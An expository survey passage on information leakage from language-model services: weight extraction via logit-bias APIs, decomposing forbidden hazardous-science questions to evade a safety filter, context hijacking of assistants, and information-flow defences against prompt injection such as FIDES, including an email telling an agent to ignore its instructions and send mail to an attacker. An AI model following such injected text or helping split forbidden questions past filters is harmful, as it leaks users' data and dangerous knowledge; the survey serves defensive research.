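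After learning of the attack, OpenAI stopped token biases from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Carlini and colleagues had a slower method that needs no log-probabilities and uses only the temperature-0 comparisons described earlier. Its best version was somewhat less precise than the main attack and used 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25.

They used the counting argument to check how much better any such attack could be. If a request can bias 300 tokens, its answer has at most about 300 possible outcomes, so it reveals at most about 8.2 bits. If the scores are spread evenly over a known range, reaching the precision they achieved takes at least about 3 requests per score. Their attack came close to that minimum because it set the biases to make each token about equally likely to win. So the bound, though very loose for prose, can be nearly exact when the attacker designs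 the requests.

The other defences all have drawbacks. Removing token biases blocks the attack but takes away a feature that customers use to steer the output. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful. A provider could limit the number of biased requests per prompt, but the limit would reveal h if it depended on h. Storing the weights at lower precision did not help, as the attack worked equally well on an open model at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

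Finlayson and colleagues doubt that providers should close the leak. The set of possible score lists is a signature of the model, and it differs even between successive versions from one training run. A customer can use it to check whether a provider has quietly replaced the model. A provider that adopts a leakage bound should decide whether to allow such checks, because they use the same information as the attack.

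### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, researchers have worked on the remaining obstacles separately:

- **Little output.** *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers parameters from hard labels, meaning that the attacker sees only the winning category and no scores. How the cost of such attacks grows with the network is in dispute, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) suggests.
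- **Unknown design.** *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker knows how the network is laid out.
- **Language-model components.** *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) deals with one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) with the other.

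Defenders have had less success. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a defence that its designers presented as the first against this kind of parameter extraction.

These advances do not yet allow an attack on a complete language model. An API user supplies tokens to the first of many layers and sees only the output of the last, so a method for one layer in isolation does not reveal the layers in between. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, and there still appears to be no published recovery of a whole production model from its answers.

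A theoretical result comes closer to copying whole models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that a learner can efficiently copy any "low-rank" language model by choosing beginnings of texts and asking how they continue. Roughly, a model is low-rank if a short list of numbers can summarise everything in the text so far that affects what comes next. The copy reproduces the model's behaviour but does not recover its original parameters. How far the theorem applies to a commercial model depends on how close that model is to being low-rank.

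### Secrets that are hard to compute

By the counting bound, large campaigns have collected enough text to contain a whole set of weights. If the exact weights are still safe, it may be because nobody knows how to compute them from the answers, which is the kind of protection cryptography relies on.

Some ciphers use a 128-bit key to encrypt text in 128-bit blocks. An attacker who chooses a few blocks and sees their encryptions usually has enough information to determine the key, because hardly any other key would give the same results. In terms of information, the whole key has leaked. But finding it by trial would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, and no known method is fast enough to be practical against a sound cipher.

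Password checks are safe for the simpler reason that each answer rules out very little. If the miniature API returned only whether u *equals* h, three questions would raise the chance of guessing h to 4/1024 instead of 8/1024, and ten questions would raise it to 11/1024 instead of certainty. For a random 128-bit password, the chance of guessing it within a trillion tries is still only about 1 in 2⁸⁸. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria calculated that the maximum leak from an equality test falls almost to zero as uncertainty about the secret grows.

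Sabelfeld and Sands point out that a policy based only on what the answers could eventually reveal can't express this difference. Enough equality tests will reveal any secret, so under such a policy, permission to run them amounts to permission to publish the secret. Volpano and Smith's *relative secrecy*, which the survey describes, accounts for time by requiring that no attacker can learn the entire value of an n-bit secret in polynomial time. Protecting only the entire value is a serious weakness for model weights. A program that published half the bits would satisfy the condition, since guessing the other half still takes exponential time, but half of a model's weights would be a substantial theft.

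A model API is unlikely to have computational secrecy of this kind for its behaviour. A cipher's designers want the encryptions an attacker has seen to be useless for predicting the next one, whereas a model's developers train it to find regularities that carry over from familiar cases to new ones. The model's answers display those regularities, so another learner can pick them up. A model could still contain some behaviour that depends on a hidden key and is hard to copy, but customers pay mainly for the regular behaviour.

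A provider can give stronger guarantees if it answers narrower questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* presents a method for outsiders to test a model for unfair treatment of different groups. The method restricts what each test reveals, and the paper proves that reconstructing the model from the tests is computationally hard under standard assumptions. The proof covers a service that returns only the results of fairness tests, and nobody has a comparable proof for an API that answers arbitrary prompts.

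### Harmless answers that add up

The secret can also be knowledge that the provider doesn't want the model to share. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that blocking forbidden answers isn't enough, because an attacker can work out the forbidden information from permitted answers.

They measure the leak by how much more strongly the attacker believes the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the belief rises from p to p′, the leakage is

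p′ · log (p′ / p).

The factor p′ in front gives less weight to changes that leave the attacker unsure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts a hundred times as much. Unlike min-entropy leakage, this measure does not count answers that make the attacker confident of something false, and a provider may not mind such answers.

In the experiments, a small model attacked a larger victim model. The attacker split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to the victim and combined the replies, usually over about six exchanges. A safety filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, checked every message in both directions. The test questions were multiple-choice items about hazardous biology and chemistry that this filter flagged as unsafe. For comparison, the researchers ran PAIR, an automated search for a wording that makes the victim answer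 a forbidden question directly.

| Attacking model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, split questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, split questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting the question leaked more information in every case and set off the filter less often, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. The experiment compares the attacker's belief before and after the whole attack, so some of the gain may come from the small model breaking the problem down. Multiple-choice questions are also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. Still, the filter checked messages one at a time and missed what they revealed together.

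Glukhov and colleagues then define a leakage bound. A defence satisfies it for given k and ε if no set of k prompts has an expected leakage above ε for any attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a specified set. They prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers, which is zero under certain independence assumptions. The theorem assumes that the k prompts are fixed in advance, but the attackers in the experiment read earlier replies before writing later questions.

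Their example of a defence is a biased coin. With probability t, the server returns the model's answer, and otherwise it returns an empty message. The correct setting is

t = ε ÷ (the most that any single answer could leak), or 1 if that is smaller.

An honest customer then gets a fraction t of the original service's usefulness. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 2 units and the provider will tolerate 1 unit over 100 requests. If we ignore dependence between answers, each request can leak at most 0.01 units, so t is 0.005 and the server answers one request in 200, which is too few for any customer to pay for.

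A cleverer defence might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence of this type also limits what honest users can learn. The information an honest user can get from an answer is at most ε, plus an allowance for how far the question is from any forbidden question and another for information that points away from forbidden answers. Someone asking about poetry may lose little, but a microbiology student could lose a great deal, because the student needs the same facts that an attacker would combine.

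To set t, the provider must also know the most that any single answer could leak, across all prompts and all the attackers it is considering. Nobody can compute this for a large language model. A provider could use an estimate from testing, but the guarantee would then fail for any prompt that leaks more than the testers found.

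## Deciding what may be released before the prompt arrives

If a designer can't estimate how much of the secret the worst possible prompt would extract, they can decide what to release before any prompt arrives. A trusted step reads the secret and computes a version that is safe to disclose. The part of the system that answers users is then given only that version and has no access to the secret.

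Suppose the server in the miniature API first works out which block of 64 numbers contains the secret h, stores the block's number b (from 1 to 16) and deletes h. It then compares each question with the middle of the block:

`b := declassify(block(h)); [•]; answer := u < 64*b - 32`

The user may send any u, as often as they like, and 64 candidates always remain. The earlier check that accepted only multiples of 64 gave the same limit, but it rejected most questions. This version answers every question, but some answers are wrong. For example, if h is 500, the server compares u with 480, so it answers "no" to u = 490 when the correct answer is "yes".

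The program satisfies the typing rule for robust declassification because it declassifies b before the attacker can influence anything. The rule then treats b as public, as if the user had already seen it, so answering questions about b releases nothing new. The user sees only the answers, and so learns at most what b would reveal.

### Differential privacy in training

If the secret is the training data, the safe version can be the weights themselves, provided that the developer trains the model with differential privacy. This is a limit on how much any one record can change the probabilities of a computation's results. Let M be a training procedure that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

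Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failures. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular text was in the training data. If we ignore δ, nothing they observe can justify raising that estimate above about 7%.

The usual training method is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction (the gradient) computed from a batch of examples. DP-SGD computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, which limits how far one example can move the weights. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise to hide each example's remaining effect.

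A later computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. Let f be any function of the weights. Then f(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of weights that f maps into S. The definition covers that set of weights, so the same ε and δ apply to f(M(D)). If f uses random numbers of its own, the argument holds for each value of them, and averaging over those values preserves the inequality. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani call this property post-processing immunity in *Differential Privacy* (2024).

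An attacker's entire campaign against a model API is a function of this kind. Once the attacker's method for choosing each prompt from earlier answers is fixed, the weights and some random numbers determine the first answer, which determines the second prompt, and so on. The complete record of prompts and answers is therefore a function of the weights and has the same ε and δ guarantee. This holds for any number of prompts, any wording and any amount of computing power, even if the provider publishes the weights.

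A provider can break this guarantee by accident, for example by adding a filter that compares each answer with the training texts to block copied passages. The filter uses the training data again, so its refusals depend directly on that data and the proof no longer covers them.

### VaultGemma

Google trained a language model this way from the start and released its weights in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

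To test for memorisation, they took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (within 10% of the original). Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had shown some memorisation. A theorem covers the untested prompts, which is not the case in an ordinary audit, so the experiment mainly helps check that the developers implemented the method correctly.

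The loss of quality is large:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary training) | GPT-2 1.5B (released in 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. They recommend that developers training privately use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they otherwise would. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each.

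Part of the loss in quality is an increase in false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before any of those articles existed. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes some wrong answers more likely.

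The guarantee also applies to single sequences, so the model can still leak training data. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. A home address that appears on fifty websites is thus outside the guarantee for practical purposes. A group of k records gets a bound of kε. Google's data mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For text with seven copies, the bound is ε = 14, which allows a factor of 1.2 million. A 75,000-word novel fills about 100 sequences, so the bound is too weak to be useful for the book as a whole, even if it appears only once.

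Actual protection can be much better than the theorem guarantees. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text before each address or number. With ordinary fine-tuning, two of the models revealed at least half of the values that had appeared ten times. With differential privacy at ε = 5, none of the four revealed any, even after 50 repetitions. The formal bound at 50 repetitions is ε = 250, which is too weak to guarantee any protection, so this result depends on the attacks they tried.

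Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model still retains whatever it memorised in its original training, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Noor and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in November 2026, and no larger one appears to have been published since.

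### Paying for privacy with each answer

DP-SGD protects the data even from someone who holds the weights, which is more than an API needs if its users see only answers. Private prediction is an alternative in which the provider withholds the models trained on the private data and releases noisy combinations of their predictions.

Each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, because the system consults the private data after the prompt arrives. In the simplest accounting, k answers that each satisfy the definition with ε₀ together satisfy it with kε₀. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) presents one such system, PMixED, which trains several models on separate parts of the private data, pulls each one's predictions towards those of a public model, and averages them. The more tokens the budget has to cover, the closer the system must pull the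 predictions to the public model's, until its answers are almost the same as that model's.

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) measure this decline against their own method, using the small model GPT-2. They train 128 add-ons to a public model, with each private record in exactly half of them, and secretly select one. For each token, every add-on makes a prediction, and the system adds noise to the selected add-on's prediction according to how much the predictions disagree. When they all agree, the token reveals nothing about which add-on was selected, so it needs no noise.

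This method kept 98% of the improvement possible without noise, over outputs of up to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens. A million tokens is only 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. With this method, an attacker guessing whether a given record was used can reach at most 51.08% accuracy after a million tokens, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

However, that guarantee concerns only which records the real add-on used, so it doesn't keep their text out of the answers. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a string in the data and found that the system produced it about equally often whether or not the real add-on had memorised it. An attacker could read the string without being able to tell which add-on was real. Differentially private training limits such leaks. If a string occurs in only one training sequence, the probability that VaultGemma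 produces it is at most about 7.4 times the probability for a model trained without that sequence, plus δ.

### Models built from separable parts

Differential privacy gives every user the same restricted view of the data. A company may instead want its engineers to benefit fully from the code they are allowed to read and not at all from the rest. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a language model for this purpose in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*.

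They divide the private data into domains, such as one per code repository. Starting from a public model, they train a separate add-on, called an expert, on each domain. When a request arrives, the system looks only at the experts for domains that the user may see, picks the few most relevant and combines their predictions. The result satisfies noninterference for everything else. Let a be the set of domains a user may see, and let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of the possible answers to request x from a model trained on dataset D. If D and D′ agree on every domain in a, then

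M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every request x.

The step that picks experts needs as much care as the experts themselves. In many modular models, developers train this step on all the data, so its choices could reveal information about domains the user is not allowed to see. Tiwari and colleagues compute the choice from the permitted domains alone. The list a must also come from a trusted source, such as the company's login system. If users could write the list into the request, they could add any domain to it, and the guarantee would protect nothing even though the mathematics still held.

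The design was tested on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as the domains. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With all 50 domains permitted, perplexity was 38% below that of the public model, compared with 48% for a single model trained on everything. With one domain permitted, the reduction was 11.5%. Answers took at most 1.9% longer, but the system used considerably more hardware because it ran three experts in parallel on three processors.

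This approach suits a moderate number of large domains. Some forums contributed hundreds of thousands of records, and differential privacy for a group that large would require an enormous amount of noise. But with millions of users, each with their own domain, training an expert for every user would take a great deal of compute, and differential privacy is the more natural choice.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) gives open language models a modular design, so an operator can leave out the parts trained on a particular owner's data. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability without damaging the model. It proposes steering a shared model's activations according to the user's permissions. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in the model's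 internal representations.

The objection applies mainly to splitting up a model that has already been trained on all the data. Tiwari and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from public data and adding the restricted parts separately. Steering loses the guarantee because the restricted data has already shaped the weights used for every user's prompt, so its protection has to be measured, as a filter's does.

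### Choosing the data before reading a stranger's text

The same order of steps can protect context data. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's files is booking a restaurant table. It needs the user's name and phone number, but the restaurant might ask for more. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attack context hijacking. In one example, the other party claims that aliens are invading and that the assistant must reveal the user's age to save the Earth.

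Their defence uses two language models. The first, the minimiser, sees the user's task t and all the user's data U, and selects what the task requires. The second talks to the other party and has only the selected data. If q is the other party's question, the answer is

A(q, t, Minimise(t, U)).

The question q does not appear inside `Minimise`, so no story can change the selection. At worst, the attacker gets everything selected.

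Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented people with 26 pieces of information each. For the easier part of the test, the table shows how often the assistant protected information that was inappropriate for the task.

| Model | One model, plain question | One model, hijacking | Two models, plain question | Two models, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
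| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

The models are old, and newer ones may resist such stories better, but the limit on what the attacker can get doesn't depend on their resistance. Hijacking still has some effect in the last column because the minimiser sometimes selects too much, and a good story then gets the second model to release data it would otherwise have withheld. The separation also makes the system somewhat less useful. With Gemini Ultra, the share of appropriate questions answered correctly fell from 98.9% to 88.7%.

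The guarantee depends on how well the minimiser selects what may be released. When the minimiser was given only the general area of the task ("health"), average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. If the minimiser leaves out something the task needs, the assistant can ask the user for permission to share it. The attacker can influence that request, and so may try to deceive the user with a story that no longer works on the minimiser.

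Later systems extend the idea. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes one that derives rules from simulated tasks and enforces them with separate checks on inputs, data and the sequence of actions. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the selection on the user's device. It scores each element on the screen for sensitivity and for relevance to the task, then keeps it, replaces it with something vaguer or removes it before sending anything to a remote model. If the screen shows a web page, though, a stranger wrote some of the text being scored, so an attacker could influence the selection before it is made.

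For many tasks, a system can't select all the data in advance. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, an agent that searches for documents decides what to look for next from what it has just read, so nobody knows at the start which documents it will need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a more basic open problem, how to work out from an ordinary-language description what data a task requires. Systems that can't select everything in advance have to track labels while the agent runs.

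### Why weights have no such step

All these designs need a version of the secret that is safe to disclose and good enough to answer from. A model can learn grammar without retaining any one document, and an assistant can book a table without medical records. But when the secret is the model's weights, no version that is safe to disclose can give the same answers.

To see why, let g be the trusted step, which turns the weights W into a supposedly safe version g(W), and let F′ be the code that answers prompts from it. To preserve the service, we need

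F′(g(W), p) = F(W, p) for every prompt p.

But then anyone who has g(W) and F′ has a working copy of the model, because they can reproduce every answer the original would give. At most, the step hides worthless details such as the order of the neurons. If g(W) is safe to disclose, so is a working copy, and the provider had no reason to keep the weights secret.

Differential privacy doesn't avoid this problem. If we treat the whole set of weights as one record, any two settings of the weights must give similar answers. A trained model might give the right next token a probability of 0.9, while a model with random weights gives it 1 in 100,000. The ratio is 90,000, but ε = 2 allows a ratio of at most about 7.4. A model that met this condition would be nearly as useless as one that satisfied noninterference. We could instead protect each parameter separately, but a thief wants all of them, and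 the bound for 100 billion parameters together is 100 billion times ε.

VaultGemma's training data has a strong privacy guarantee even though its weights are public, so the two secrets are separate. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also treat copying a model's abilities as a different threat from the one their method addresses.

### Serving a different model

The nearest substitute is to give up the requirement that the answers stay the same. A provider can use its best model W to train a smaller model W′, and put only W′ on the servers that handle requests. Every answer then depends on W only through W′, so an attacker can't learn more about W than W′ contains, however many prompts they send. If W has 100 billion 8-bit parameters and W′ has 10 billion, the leak about W is at most 80 billion bits out of 800 billion, by the counting argument. The same limit applies to a server attacker, as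 long as W is never on the machines they control.

Customers get a weaker model, and this step does not protect W′ itself. The limit in bits may also offer little commercial protection. If W′ can do most of what W does, a competitor who copies W′ has most of what they wanted, even though nine-tenths of the bits in W remain secret. A provider that uses this design should therefore choose a W′ that it could accept having copied.

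Altering a model without shrinking it has similar limits. A provider could hide the exact weights by adding random noise to them before deployment, but a thief who recovered the noisy weights would have a model exactly as good as the one customers use. Leaving out a particular ability is more useful. In a modular design like that of Tiwari and colleagues, the provider could keep one expert off the public servers, and no prompt could then reveal anything about that expert's weights. Training a complete model to refuse certain questions does not achieve this, because the knowledge may still be in the weights and another prompt may bring it out.

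Each new version also counts as another release. If a provider trains a series of public models from the same W, an attacker can combine information from all of them, so the provider has to judge the whole series together.

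## Confining a model that nobody has verified

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as an email account or a payment service. When nobody can select its data in advance, the system has to track secret and untrusted text while the agent runs, even though nobody can predict what the model will do with that text.

### Labels around an arbitrary function

The solution is to assume nothing about the model. Treat it as an arbitrary function f that takes pieces of text x₁ to xₙ and random numbers r, and returns an output y:

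y = f(x₁, …, xₙ, r)

Each piece of text has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and the output gets the combined label:

label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

⊔ combines labels as before, so the output is secret if any input is secret and untrusted if any input is untrusted. Every prompt and output passes through the gateway, a small trusted program that attaches the labels and blocks any action they don't allow.

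If the output is labelled public, every input was public. Two runs that differ only in their secrets then give f the same inputs, so every possible output has the same probability in both. This assumes that the gateway's choice of inputs did not depend on a secret. The proof holds whatever f computes, so secrets are safe even if an attacker trained the model.

The list of inputs must be complete, however. If a developer fine-tuned the model on a customer's contracts, or if the server keeps memory between requests, secrets reach f without a label.

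The table applies the rule to an agent that can read a user's request, a confidential contract and a web page written by a stranger. It treats the request as public and trusted.

| What the model has read | Label of its output | May the agent send it to an outsider? | May it trigger a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Public, trusted | Yes | Yes |
| Request and contract | Secret, trusted | Only if someone declassifies it | Yes |
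| Request and web page | Public, untrusted | Yes | Only if someone endorses it |
| All three | Secret, untrusted | No | No |

In the last row, the gateway can't determine which words of the output came from which source. A polite one-line reply might encode the contract price in its wording because the web page contained an instruction to do so. The rule for nonmalleable information flow therefore forbids both declassifying and endorsing such an output. Either the system must keep the contract and the web page apart before the model reads them, or somebody must explicitly accept the risk.

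### A hostile email

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker.

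Once the model has read the emails, everything it produces is secret and untrusted. If it follows the attacker's instructions and proposes the call, the gateway blocks it, because untrusted text may have caused the call and the attacker isn't a permitted reader. The gateway doesn't need to detect that the email is an attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

However, the gateway must also refuse to send the summary to the manager, because that call comes from the same untrusted conversation. Restrictive labels spread through the history until the agent can do very little. Such designs differ mainly in how they limit this spread.

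### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps most untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A trusted component called the planner manages that model's conversation. When a tool returns text with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, the planner stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then do the user's task in three steps:

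1. Read the emails, which the planner stores as `#emails`.
2. Ask a second model to summarise `#emails`, and store the result as `#summary`.
3. Send `#summary` to the manager.

The second model reads the hostile email but has no tools. The main model chooses all three steps without seeing any email, so the decision to send remains trusted even though the summary isn't. This design follows a pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. FIDES adds labels and hides text only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive.

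Confidentiality labels in FIDES can list the people who may read a text. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

An attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the second model to leave it blank. To prevent this, a designer must also require the message's content to be trusted, but then the agent can't send summaries of strangers' emails.

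### Yes-or-no answers

Some tasks require the main model to use information from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting. In FIDES, the main model can query the second model about whether the email does so and restrict the reply to yes or no. The reply's label then records its type as well as its confidentiality and integrity. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to free text. The designer may let the main model act on an untrusted yes-or-no value but not on untrusted free text.

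This is an endorsement, justified because it gives an attacker little influence. A single yes-or-no reply can't contain a new instruction, and a choice among n options gives an attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence. But this limit applies to each reply separately, so an agent that asks enough narrow questions about an email could reconstruct a whole account number from the replies. A designer who uses this exception should limit both the size of each reply and the number of replies per task.

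A small output can also do a lot of harm if it controls an important decision. If the user asks the agent to delete a folder when an email says the project is over, the sender can get the folder deleted by controlling one bit of output.

### Which FIDES rules amount to robustness

FIDES has two basic rules for tool calls. Under the integrity rule, a call with important consequences may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send information only to people whom the label lists as readers.

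Costa and colleagues note that enforcing only the integrity rule gives a form of robust declassification. The agent may then send a secret to someone who is not on the list of readers, but only if nothing untrusted influenced the call, so the user presumably wanted the release. Enforcing both rules forbids such releases.

In the tests, email and messaging tools could send a message if its recipients were permitted readers or if the call was trusted. The trust check used only the label on the decision to make the call and ignored the labels on the arguments. This is weaker than the typing rule for robust declassification, which requires both the decision and the released data to be trusted.

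Suppose a user asks a model to email a summary of the week's emails to an outside consultant. The user's request alone determines the call, so the call counts as trusted. A hostile email could still make the second model copy a password from another email into the summary, and the tested rule would allow the message to be sent. The full integrity rule would block it because the summary is untrusted.

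The formal guarantee for secrecy is also weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which forbids copying secret data into public places but does not limit what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. If an agent books a taxi only when a confidential diary contains a hospital appointment, the taxi company learns something about the diary even if it receives none of the text. Costa and colleagues regard noninterference as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a publicly visible tool afterwards. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

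### What the FIDES tests found

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 attack goals, which are planted in text that the agent reads. With GPT-4o and no rules, 152 genuine attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Some still succeeded against FIDES because its main model could open a variable and read the hostile text. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

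This zero is less impressive than it sounds. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that at least one attack used, whereas a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The count also excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as one that makes it recommend a particular destination.

The tests are more informative about how much useful work remains possible. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the reasoning model o1 when nobody was attacking.

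| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with rules | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding text recovers much of the loss, except in travel. Many of the remaining failures in banking are deliberate, because the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow any instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The researchers left the yes-or-no mechanism out of the tests, so the results provide no evidence about its safety.

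### Noninterference for a model that samples at random

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee that covers random sampling. The paper defines LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can send text to a model, run the reply as code, clear a conversation or make a temporary copy of it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

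Because the model samples its replies, the proof has to compare probabilities. Consider an observer who sees only public values. For each starting state, list the probability of everything this observer might see at the end. The total may be less than 1, because the program may hang or stop when it breaks a rule. Call two such lists μ and ν *compatible* if there is a third list ω such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome, and the total of ω is at most 1.

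A program satisfies the condition if any two starting states that differ only in their secrets give compatible lists.

Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 0.5 under one secret and otherwise hangs. Under another secret, it prints "yes" with probability 0.3, "no" with probability 0.3, and otherwise hangs. Taking the larger probability for each printed outcome gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which does not exceed 1, so the lists are compatible. The difference could come entirely from when the program hangs. But if one secret gives "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other gives "no" with probability 0.9, the total is 1.8 and the program fails the test.

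If the program always finishes, compatible lists must be identical, and the condition becomes ordinary noninterference for probabilities. If it sometimes hangs, the statistical distance between the lists (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the average of the two chances of hanging. In the compatible example, the distance is 0.25 and the limit is 0.45. A program that rarely hangs therefore leaks very little in one run.

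To prove that every LLMbda program meets the condition, Garby and colleagues imagine a second version of the program. This version skips any step that involves a secret and uses a dummy value instead, so it behaves identically for both secrets. It also produces each public outcome at least as often as the real program does, because it never hangs in the steps it skips. Its probabilities serve as the list ω.

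The theorem covers programs that the model writes while the agent is running, and it assumes nothing about what the replies contain. The researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The program that runs the agents is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software itself and not only to a description of it. The proofs do not cover the network call to the model. The result linking the software to the theory assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation sent and fresh random numbers. A provider whose server let earlier requests affect later replies would violate that assumption.

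### Endorsement that leaves secrets alone

LLMbda's `endorse` operation replaces a value's integrity label and leaves its confidentiality label unchanged. A program that endorses a secret password gets a trusted password that is still secret. The operation also has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to write `endorse` into such code.

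Garby and colleagues prove a property they call insulated noninterference. It guarantees that secrets don't affect, in the sense just defined, what is seen by an observer who can see public values, both trusted and untrusted. This holds whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. In the worst case, an agent that endorses a hostile email in full and follows its instructions may pay the wrong person, but it can't send a secret to a public address.

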